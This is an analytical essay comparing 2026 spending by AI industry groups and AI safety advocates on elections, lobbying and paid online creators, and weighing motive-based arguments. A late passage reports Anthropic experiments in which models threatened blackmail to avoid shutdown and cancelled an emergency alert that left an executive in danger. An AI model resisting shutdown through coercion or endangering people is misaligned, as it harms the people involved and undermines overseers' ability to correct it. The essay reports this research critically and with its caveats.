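The most likely explanation is that the list counts $50 million twice. It includes $25 million from Marc Andreessen, $25 million from Ben Horowitz and $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm they own. Federal rules can require a committee to attribute a firm's gift to its owners as well, so the same money may appear under both the firm's name and theirs. Without the duplicate, the list totals $75.1 million, which is very close to Citation Needed's total and consistent with the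 cash that was left.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the midterms. This total may also count the same $50 million twice, once as the firm's and once as the founders'. If so, the true figure is closer to $130 million.

Donors on this side can also withdraw their pledges. Hashim and Irwin report that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI staff. The network reported no new donations between July and September.

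Other industry groups' spending is harder to total. Leading the Future has an affiliated 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which spends undisclosed amounts campaigning for the industry. The Nation (2026) lists four committees linked to Meta: Forge the Future Project, Making Our Tomorrow, American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. As the last name suggests, some of Meta's political money goes to state politics, and tallies of congressional races leave that money out. Innovation Council Action is also outside Leading the Future's accounts, so none of the seven figures includes its money.

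### What both sides spent on the 2026 elections

Election spending is the easiest kind to compare, because super PACs on both sides report to the same agency and must disclose large expenditures for or against candidates within a day or two. Stan's post-election article, which uses White's tracker, puts the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a consistent figure of $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency committees together, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign, filed on 3 December, could still change the totals a little.

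The $79 million includes spending by both sides. Public First, the main opponent of Leading the Future, calls for stronger AI safeguards and also has one super PAC for each party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by July, when its primary campaigns were largely over, so Public First's share was about $26 million.

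Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election. Public First had spent $1.1 million on it by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This brought the totals to roughly $35 million for the industry's network and $27 million for its rival. Other committees on both sides spent the remaining $17 million or so.

In the most expensive race, the spending advantage was reversed. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law, in a Democratic congressional primary. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him.

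The AI committees' combined $79 million is a small part of American election spending. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion in outside money in the year's House and Senate races, and $79 million equals 2 percent of that. President Trump's super PAC spent $471 million, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), which is about six times the AI committees' total.

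### Anthropic's money

Public First's finances are the clearest example of funding that does not fit the two-camp picture. Its parent organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit whose largest known donor is the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million early in 2026 and later raised the total to $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

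Sledge reports that Anthropic barred its money from going to elections. According to Koltai's figures from FEC filings, Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a bipartisan one. If the restriction covers all of Anthropic's $40 million, the full $24.3 million came from other donors.

A restriction of this kind also may not prevent a donation from increasing election spending. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half of it on staff and issue advertising. If a company gives $10 million for those purposes only, the nonprofit can move its own $10 million to elections. Election spending then rises by $10 million, even though the company's money went only to staff and issue advertising.

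The headline totals for industry and safety-movement money place Anthropic on both sides. The Campaign Legal Center groups the company with OpenAI as "Big AI" and includes its gifts in the $180 million of industry money, while the Bull Moose Project counts Anthropic's founders among the safety movement's donors.

Other donors are nearly as hard to assign to a side. Chen lists employees of the leading AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation among the funders of safety work. Hashim and Irwin say that OpenAI employees have donated to oppose Leading the Future, which their company's president helped fund. People within OpenAI therefore disagree, as do the companies, so sorting donations by the donor's employer can put them on the wrong side.

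### A like-for-like comparison

The table below separates money by what it pays for and gives Anthropic its own column. "Not totalled" means someone could calculate a figure from public filings. "Not separable" means organisations report the money only as part of a larger figure, and "undisclosed" means the law does not require them to publish it.

| | Safety advocates | Anthropic | Other AI companies and investors |
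|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical research** | $336m from Coefficient, 2017–2024, including any policy grants | Not separable from product development | Not separable from product development |
| **Policy work** | Included above | Part of $40m to Public First Action | Not totalled |
| **Persuasion of the public** | Not totalled; FLI alone is spending millions | Part of the same $40m | Undisclosed for Build American AI |
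| **Elections, 2025–26** | About $27m from Public First, plus about $5m from newer groups | Amodei's $1m, included in the $27m | About $35m from Leading the Future, without Meta |
| **Lobbying** | Not totalled | Included in the industry figure | $130m in 2025 |
| **Product marketing** | None, as they sell no AI | Not separable | Not separable |

The newer groups in the elections row are Guardrails Alliance, which had spent $1.2 million by mid-October, and Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million. The $5 million total is approximate because Tomorrow Together may not spend everything it announced.

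The lobbying figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), which names Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet as big spenders. It is less precise than it looks because American lobbying reports list the issues an organisation lobbied on and a total amount, but do not divide the amount among the issues. If a company spends $5 million lobbying on AI, taxes and immigration, an analyst has to decide how much to count as AI lobbying. Lobbying on AI has also spread well beyond AI companies. Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues.

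### Why the ratio reverses

With these figures, either side can claim to be hopelessly outspent.

| What counts | Safety side | Industry side | Who spends more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's whole map against Leading the Future's election spending | $2,879m | $35m | Safety, 82 to 1 |
| The two main networks' election spending | $27m | $35m | Industry, 1.3 to 1 |
| The same, plus lobbying | $27m | $165m | Industry, 6 to 1 |
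| The same, plus research and policy grants | $363m | $165m | Safety, 2.2 to 1 |
| Election spending, with Public First classed as industry | $5m | $62m | Industry, 12 to 1 |

The first comparison compares more than a decade of one side's research, advocacy and planned giving with one election cycle of the other side's political spending. The third leaves out lobbying by safety groups, so it exaggerates the industry's lead. The fourth compares eight years of grants with a year or two of political spending, and leaves out the industry's own research. The second and fifth each compare both sides' election spending over the same period. The sides are fairly close if Public First counts as a safety group, but the industry is far ahead if it counts as industry.

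Product marketing could reverse the fourth result again. The Campaign Legal Center puts the American AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025. If companies spent 1 percent of that on marketing, they would add $410 million to the industry's total. The total would then be $575 million, and the industry would lead by 1.6 to 1. Chatbot advertisements seldom mention superintelligence, but they can still improve people's opinion of the companies that want to build it. Whether to count this spending is debatable, and safety advocates have no equivalent expense.

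Spending to persuade the public matters most to the symmetry objection, but that row of the table has the least data. Election spending is a poor substitute because Koltai found that many of the committees' advertisements don't mention AI. Lobbying and research spending are poor substitutes too, since lobbyists address officials and researchers mostly address one another. The records support only a narrow comparative claim, that the two sides spent similar amounts on the 2026 congressional elections, and only if Public First counts as a safety group. They don't show which side spends more on changing the public's mind about superintelligence.

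Weiss-Blatt's totals also don't establish that the safety side is ahead in that row, because its spending is easier to trace. Coefficient publishes its grants, and Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more, so a critic can easily add them up. A technology company's spending on its public image is included in much larger accounts and is harder to identify. The safety side can therefore look like the bigger spender even if it spends less.

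### What disclosure law reveals and hides

Election donations are not disclosed as openly as grants. Leading the Future's filings show that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million between them. The largest donor in the Public First super PACs' filings is Public First Action, and the filings don't show who funds it. Anthropic announced its own gifts. Otherwise, the public might not have known that an AI developer was funding the main network supporting AI regulation.

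Transformer, a publication sympathetic to AI regulation, objects to this secrecy in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It also points out that Leading the Future's openness has limits. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, so OpenAI can say it is staying out of the midterms. Perplexity, an AI search company legally barred from funding elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity called Perplex AI.

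Leading the Future is more secretive about the companies it pays. A super PAC must report who receives its money, and in May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained that Think Big and American Mission had avoided this requirement. By then, Think Big had made 96.8 percent of its payments to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made 94.4 percent of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group.

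Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave addresses at mail centres in Nevada. Neither had a website. Summit Ridge's reported work included television advertisements, text messages and banking fees. Its only other known client was a Florida committee funded by Leading the Future.

Sledge's investigation later put the total routed through the new companies at more than $30 million. Bot Mutiny gives the components as $21.3 million through Lantern and $17.4 million through Summit Ridge, which add up to $38.7 million.

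Whether this broke the law depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are genuine contractors. A committee that hires a genuine contractor can usually report only that contractor, even if the contractor pays others to do some of the work. The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies are extensions of the super PACs, which would require the committees to name the firms that made and placed the advertisements. Its evidence is circumstantial, and Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. A ruling may take a long time because the FEC doesn't have enough commissioners to act on the complaint.

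Leading the Future's arrangement hides its pollsters, consultants and advertising firms, so outsiders can't see in detail how the network tries to persuade people. It isn't astroturfing, because it doesn't hide who pays for the advertisements or which candidates they target. Its secrecy is a bigger problem for researchers comparing the two sides' methods, while Public First Action's is a bigger problem for voters who want to know whose interests are behind a message.

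The records also have a timing gap, because super PACs report large expenditures sooner than donations. As a result, Citation Needed's July figures showed that the Public First committees had spent $20.8 million but raised only $9.2 million. Building the Future, a new super PAC that supports data centres, reported no donations up to 30 September, then spent $400,000 on a Senate race in October. A pre-election report, due on 22 October, covered donations up to 14 October. Voters could not learn who had given after that date until the reports of 3 December, a month after the election.

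## What the funders of each side stand to gain

Defenders of the safety movement often answer the symmetry objection by comparing motives instead of budgets. They say AI companies campaign to make money, whereas advocates campaign because they are frightened. The claim about companies is easy to support, but the claim about advocates is harder because two of the movement's main donors helped finance a leading AI company, and some rules and warnings may be good for business.

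### The industry's stake

Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. OpenAI also let current and former employees sell up to $30 million of shares each. More than 600 sold shares, for a total of $6.6 billion, or roughly $11 million each. A law that made these companies less valuable would therefore cost their executives, their investors and many of their staff money.

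The cost to AI companies depends on the law. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* reports an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety regulation adds at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. On a $1 billion training run, that is $10 million to $20 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A prohibition on superintelligence could cost far more. If it cut OpenAI's valuation by a tenth, shareholders would lose $85 billion, about a thousand times what all the AI committees spent on the 2026 elections. The industry therefore has a much stronger financial reason to fight a buy-in test than to fight a reporting requirement.

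Companies don't always campaign openly for what they want. OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules while publicly calling for more government involvement, according to a passage reproduced in *AIs and alignment with human values*.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn has funded both warnings about AI and companies that build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* describes him as an early investor in the AI laboratory DeepMind and a co-founder of FLI. In 2021 he invested $25 million in Anthropic and led its $124 million Series A, an early funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, also provided some of Anthropic's initial funding.

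The 2024 Salon article covers how the two men came to invest, but not what they own now. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned 2026 essay, adds that Tallinn is an observer on Anthropic's board. It doesn't give either man's current stake or describe any arrangement for keeping their shares separate from their grants. Its totals contradict one another, so it is more reliable on relationships than on amounts.

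A donor who sold their Anthropic shares would have no further stake in the company. If the donor instead moved the shares into a charity, they could no longer get rich from them, but the charity's grant budget would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value. The same applies to the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away most of their equity.

Coefficient also has family and work ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker as Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found no safeguard that would prevent such influence.

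The essay's most specific example is SaferAI, a group that scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices. Tallinn is its main funder, an Anthropic researcher advises it on its methods, and it publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but SaferAI has downgraded it three times, to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain as simple favouritism.

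Money can also shape a field without anybody acting in bad faith. This could happen if AI companies make their safety-minded employees rich, the employees donate to groups that assess those companies, and groups with unwelcome conclusions struggle to find other donors. Few of these groups could afford to lose a major funder. The revenue of Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI breach, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. METR, which tests AI models before their release, sought donors outside the usual network, but it still depends on the companies for access to their models.

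This is a problem for anyone who relies on such groups to hold Anthropic to account. But it is weak evidence that the groups manufacture panic, because that kind of pressure would tend to keep their warnings mild enough for the companies to tolerate.

Funding a campaign for a ban would also be an odd way for an Anthropic shareholder to make money, since a ban would stop the work that much of the company's value depends on. A temporary, partial pause could benefit an investor, though, by letting a company catch up with its rivals. FLI's 2023 letter, which Tallinn and Elon Musk signed, applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, so rivals who were behind could have kept training up to that level and closed the gap. Musk announced his own AI company four months later. Neither fact proves that catching up was the purpose.

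### Rules that suit large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Safety rules could allow this if compliance has a high fixed cost. Suppose a law requires audits and staff that cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion, but 20 percent for a competitor that takes in $100 million. Legislators can avoid the problem by exempting small developers, and then the law burdens the largest companies most. If costs instead rise in proportion to training spending, as Alexander's 1 to 2 percent would imply, big companies gain little over small ones.

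Critics with very different politics take the danger of regulatory capture seriously. A 2025 article in *AI & Society* argues, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to capture by powerful incumbents. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues from a libertarian position that fear of superintelligence is already leading to decisions that make AI more concentrated and less transparent. Some people inside the safety movement are uneasy too. In the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that supporters of regulation have thought much about how capture could make an AI catastrophe more likely. Another commenter there gives the supporters' usual answer, that regulation often misfires but having none would be worse.

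It is unclear whether the companies' own proposals would benefit them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to have "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies' models, and for the companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls these remedies "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is slowing down. Limits that the leading companies set together could protect them from competing with one another, but would be a risky way to shut out other competitors, because any company outside the agreement could use the time to catch up.

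### Danger as advertising

The New Republic makes a different accusation, that AI companies use warnings to sell their product. Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and Anthropic announced its $30 billion round 17 days later. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too", arguing that a technology that could destabilise civilisation must also be worth a great deal. It also says Amodei's proposed remedies are too modest for someone who believes his own warnings.

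The timing proves little, since investors rarely settle a $30 billion deal in 17 days and much of the negotiation probably came first. Whether a warning helps a company also depends on what it warns about. Some customers will want a model that can find flaws in any computer network, because it sounds powerful. But a warning that a model might ignore its instructions makes it sound like a bad purchase, and a lawyer could later quote that warning in court. Amodei's essay contains both kinds of warning, covering AI systems that go rogue and people who use AI for mass destruction.

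Amodei (2024) had given his own explanation about 15 months earlier, in the October essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that he stressed risks partly because AI companies that dwell on benefits "can come off like propagandists". He also thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investor's phrase for praising what you own. This may well be sincere, but it also shows that he had considered how warnings would affect the company's reputation. The essay then describes how enormous the benefits could be.

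### Alexander's rebuttal

On 15 October 2026, Scott Alexander answered these accusations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguishes three versions. The first is that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful. The second is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third, and most popular, is regulatory capture. He calls all three "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

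**Independent experts worry just as much.** Alexander relies mainly on a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. By his account, over half of the respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two percent wanted safety research prioritized more. He describes the respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation.

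Grace explains the 2023 survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and describes the other rounds as very similar. Her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and the team paid people to take part. About 15 percent did, or 2,778 researchers. Each received one of several versions of the extinction question at random. The median answer was 5 percent on most versions and 10 percent on one.

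The main worry about such a survey is that frightened researchers were more likely to answer it. Grace checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median estimate was also 5 percent. Estimates were much higher in an audience that had selected itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before a Harvard event on the subject, the median attendee put the risk between 40 and 60 percent.

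Grace also compared academics with industry researchers, the comparison most relevant to Alexander's argument. Both groups had medians of at least 5 percent. That supports the claim that independent researchers see a serious risk, though not quite the claim that they are "just as concerned".

The survey has limits that Alexander passes over:

- About 85 percent of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 didn't take part. Her checks make a large bias unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one.
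- Wording matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 38 and 51 percent of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. "Over half" in 2024 could reflect growing concern, or partly the choice of question.
- Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects, and Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates.
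- Grace argues that she has little reason to please her funders because money for this work has been easy to find. But funders may offer money readily because they like the results. Her better evidence is that the project spent about $100,000 on payments to respondents, which reduce bias.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek the arguments out. The result is in tension with Grace's finding that respondents who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, although the two surveys measured different things. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers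 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Alexander is less careful when he discusses individuals. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a few lines after saying that Hinton quit Google in 2023 to sound the alarm. He also notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, isn't worried and runs a $3 billion AI company. This invites readers to discount LeCun's view for the same reason that Alexander rejects in Amodei's case.

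His examples of people who left are stronger. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, risking $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic, and wrote in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), "This is not a marketing stunt." People who lose money by speaking out are unlikely to be doing it for profit. They are also an unrepresentative sample, since employees who saw no danger had no reason to resign over it. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent, and Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts it at about 50 percent, both far above the typical researcher's estimate.

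**The executives were worried about AI before they had companies.** Alexander presents a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI. Amodei did not yet work in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped competing organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race.

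This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Salon's evidence about other founders is less clear. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" a year after co-founding DeepMind, and Sam Altman gave similar warnings in the year he co-founded OpenAI. Salon accepts that such people were sincere but draws a harsher conclusion, that they started the race they now want the authority to manage.

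The fact that someone expressed concern about AI early on also doesn't show what they want today. A person can believe in a danger for ten years, then come to own a company and favour the remedies that cost it least.

**The plots would be "incredibly dumb".** This argument has some merit. A company that tells the public its product may kill everyone invites strict laws and gives its staff a reason to leave. But executives sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one would be less foolish if they expected governments to do very little. Anthropic's fundraising also suggests that years of warnings did not scare investors away.

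### What the rebuttal leaves standing

Alexander refutes the claims that only people with something to sell believe in the danger of AI and that Amodei made it up to benefit Anthropic. His case against the charge that such warnings are a distraction is weaker, because even a sincere warning can draw attention away from other subjects.

He doesn't refute the narrower forms of regulatory capture, since executives who sincerely fear AI can still lobby for the version of safety that suits them. His three arguments are also about companies and their leaders, so they don't answer the questions about Tallinn's and Moskovitz's investments.

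Alexander's strategy shows how a sincere safety policy can benefit particular companies. In *Against SURA* (2026), he prefers a global pause. If that fails, he wants the AI companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can use their lead to make superintelligence safe. Vitalik Buterin, the source of FLI's largest gift, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to letting the self-declared good guys accelerate. A major donor to the safety movement is therefore arguing against a plan that would favour companies like Anthropic, which is hard to explain if donors are simply protecting their investments.

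People can distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. When several chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, replied with a *Statement* (2026) from its director, Evan Greer. She said that nobody could really trust "these self-interested billionaires", but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to pass strict rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. Greer uses the executives' motives to decide who should write the rules, and leaves the size of the danger to be judged on other evidence.

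Some claims by people with a financial stake can be checked against later events. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about AI's capabilities against 18 months of progress. Company leaders, who had the most to gain from hype, were only a little too optimistic. The general public and expert forecasters of world events underestimated progress the most. Anyone who had ignored the executives because they held shares would have made a worse forecast. Predictions of extinction can't be scored that way, so they need indirect checks, such as whether models disobey instructions in tests and whether outsiders get the same results. A financial stake is a good reason to make those checks, but pointing to the stake doesn't replace them.

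## Advertising, paid creators, funded journalism and citizen groups compared

A financial stake doesn't show how anyone campaigns. An investor can pay for an honest advertisement, and a frightened philanthropist can pay for a dishonest one. To compare the two sides' methods, it helps to ask the same five questions about every campaign:

1. Is the sponsor public?
2. Does the message itself tell the audience who paid?
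3. Did the sponsor write or approve the words?
4. Is the message accurate?
5. Does it pose as spontaneous?

The first two answers can differ, because a charity may list a grant on its website where viewers of the resulting video never see it. A script becomes a problem when viewers think they are hearing a creator's own opinion, but using one isn't wrong in itself, since actors in advertisements read scripts too.

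### Advertising

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation, on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, writes that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (虎嗅网, 2026), a critical essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts North Carolina's share at $1.2 million. FLI announced the campaign under its own name, so a viewer who notices only the campaign's name can find the sponsor with one search.

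The first two advertisements, *Wisdom* and *Hands*, show children on bicycles, a young guitarist, a farmer and a carpenter. The script credits American hands with building the country and calls human intelligence the most important kind. The lines that Hardin quotes don't mention superintelligence or extinction, although extreme risks are the reason FLI exists. They make almost no claims that could be false. But somebody who supports regulation because of *Hands* has learned nothing about superintelligence from it, so their answer would be of little use in a buy-in test.

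FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, made claims at the launch that are easier to dispute. He said that AI is "already erasing human jobs", which is hard to measure because some employers may blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause. He also said that Silicon Valley designs its technology to replace people rather than help them, which is too sweeping a claim about products that millions of people choose to use.

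The launch also featured Megan Garcia, who brought the first American lawsuit against an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. 虎嗅网 objects that an $8 million campaign gives one family's tragedy extra political weight. It does, but Garcia was describing her own experience and had already testified before Congress. Her case supports regulating chatbots for children, which is a separate question from whether anyone should build superintelligence.

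On the industry's side, Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the Leading the Future network, has a $10 million campaign. In scripts for online creators, it argues that safety regulation would make the United States lose the technology race. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and whether it is right depends heavily on the kind of regulation. Safety rules that cost as little as Scott Alexander estimates are unlikely to decide the race, but a long halt could.

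The two advertising campaigns are fairly similar in method, since both organisations put out a patriotic message under a name that sounds like a cause. But the public can more easily find out who paid for FLI's campaign, because FLI's largest gift came from a known donor, Vitalik Buterin, while Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

### Paid creators

Build American AI also offered TikTok creators with mid-sized followings $5,000 per video, according to 虎嗅网's account of a WIRED investigation. The creators were to follow a supplied script and would be paid within days of posting. At that price, a tenth of a $10 million budget would buy 200 videos.

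OpenAI told WIRED that it has no organisational relationship with Leading the Future and gave it no company money. This statement is compatible with Greg Brockman's personal gifts and doesn't address the offers. Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale is an early supporter of the network, declined to comment, as did Perplexity.

A larger campaign ran on X for over a year. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, November 2026) identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) adds that Anthropic was also a target.

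Dowdell traces the campaigns to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that WIRED had earlier linked to similar work. Most of the posts showed no sign of sponsorship. One influencer labelled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI, which is good evidence of who paid for that post. Dowdell links other campaigns to Innovation Council Action, but less directly.

None of this shows who paid for the posts about Nvidia, since a company can benefit from a campaign without funding it. But Model Republic published its data, so others can test the pattern. If Dowdell is right about the payments, this is the clearest case on either side of a sponsor paying many people who posed as independent.

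#### ControlAI's sponsorships

ControlAI pays creators because they have audiences it lacks. The videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration had 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million.

ControlAI can have as much control over the wording as Build American AI does. The animation channel Rational Animations explains in *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter* that one of its writers wrote the script with ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and that ControlAI gave extensive feedback through several drafts. The channel published these details with the script, so anyone who reads them knows that the video is advocacy and whose it is.

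The script is less careful about expert opinion. It cites the 2023 statement on extinction risk, then turns to how AI could become able to kill everyone and why so many scientists, chief executives and world leaders "expect this". The signatories agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority, which is a much weaker claim. Another ControlAI-backed video is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

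SciShow's Hank Green doesn't simply repeat his sponsor's beliefs. He told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with both critics of AI hype and people who fear extinction. *Zebras all the way down*, a hostile blog post on fromjason.xyz, accuses Green of leaving out "extinction" when he read the 2023 statement aloud in *We've Lost Control of AI*. If he did, he misquoted the statement in a way that made its warning milder.

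#### Grants, quotas and recruitment

Some funders pay creators to cover a subject but don't give them a script. FLI's digital media accelerator had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Some of the videos that safety groups support cover how fast AI is improving or odd behaviour in existing systems, and don't mention extinction.

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, requires fellows to devote 60 percent of their content to AI's effects on society. The rule does not prescribe a conclusion. A fellow could meet it by discussing automation at work, and Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator in the programme, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

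A quota can still change what an audience believes, even if every video is balanced, because followers who suddenly see six videos a week about AI may conclude that the subject has become urgent. If the creator mentioned the fellowship, followers could take it into account, but those who never hear about it would assume the creator had independently decided to cover AI more often.

FLI's recruitment of ordinary people raises a harder question about disclosure. 虎嗅网 describes a page where an agency called People First seeks creators for Protect What's Human. The agency wants construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, doesn't require a large following, and pays within 10 to 15 working days. Participants follow a shared framework and revise their drafts before posting.

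People First (2023) tells prospective clients in a sales presentation that they can review and approve creators' drafts. The client then owns the content and can reuse it in paid advertising. The presentation describes the agency's general service three years before FLI's campaign, so it doesn't prove that FLI approved any creator's words. But if FLI bought the usual service, it could have edited a video that looked like one teacher's personal opinion.

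Whether that would be deceptive depends mostly on disclosure. A teacher who really worries about AI and says that FLI paid for the video isn't misleading viewers. Without that disclosure, the teacher would be doing what Dowdell accuses the X influencers of doing. 虎嗅网 doesn't establish which of these happened, so it would be wrong to count the campaign as either open or covert.

#### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

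On 5 September 2026, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder released a video about refusing a large fee to warn her viewers that AI would kill them. According to 虎嗅网, she said the offer came from a lobbying agency that wouldn't name its client. She said the script was already complete and specified which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look.

Hossenfelder also said that buyers exist for both alarming and optimistic messages, and that most such deals stay secret. She provided no contract or agency name that others could check. She had no obvious reason to invent the story, though a video on the subject would attract viewers. If it is accurate, someone tried to buy covert, scripted alarm about AI. Her story doesn't show that FLI, ControlAI or any other known organisation was the client, or that other creators accepted.

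#### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the Frame fellows how he rescued a video that had flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video then reached 10 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he based the new word on a detail buried in Anthropic's paper.

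Besides the blackmail test, Anthropic's researchers did build a scenario in which an executive was trapped in a dangerously hot server room and a model could cancel the emergency alert. Many models cancelled it. The researchers called the set-up extremely contrived.

People who see only the word "murder" in the video's title also won't learn the conditions behind the blackmail results, though those who watch the whole video may. Anthropic tested 16 models, and the highest blackmail rate was 96 percent, for its own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. 虎嗅网 points out that the researchers had closed off nearly every legitimate alternative. In control runs, without a threatened shutdown or a conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in real use.

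This example shows exaggeration, but it is weak evidence that donors manufacture opinion. The research came from an AI company, and the newspaper doesn't report that anyone paid Spartz to change the title. YouTube's audience rewarded him for the change, as it would have rewarded an exaggerated title about a cure for cancer. A ban on philanthropic grants for videos would not have affected his title.

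### Funded journalism

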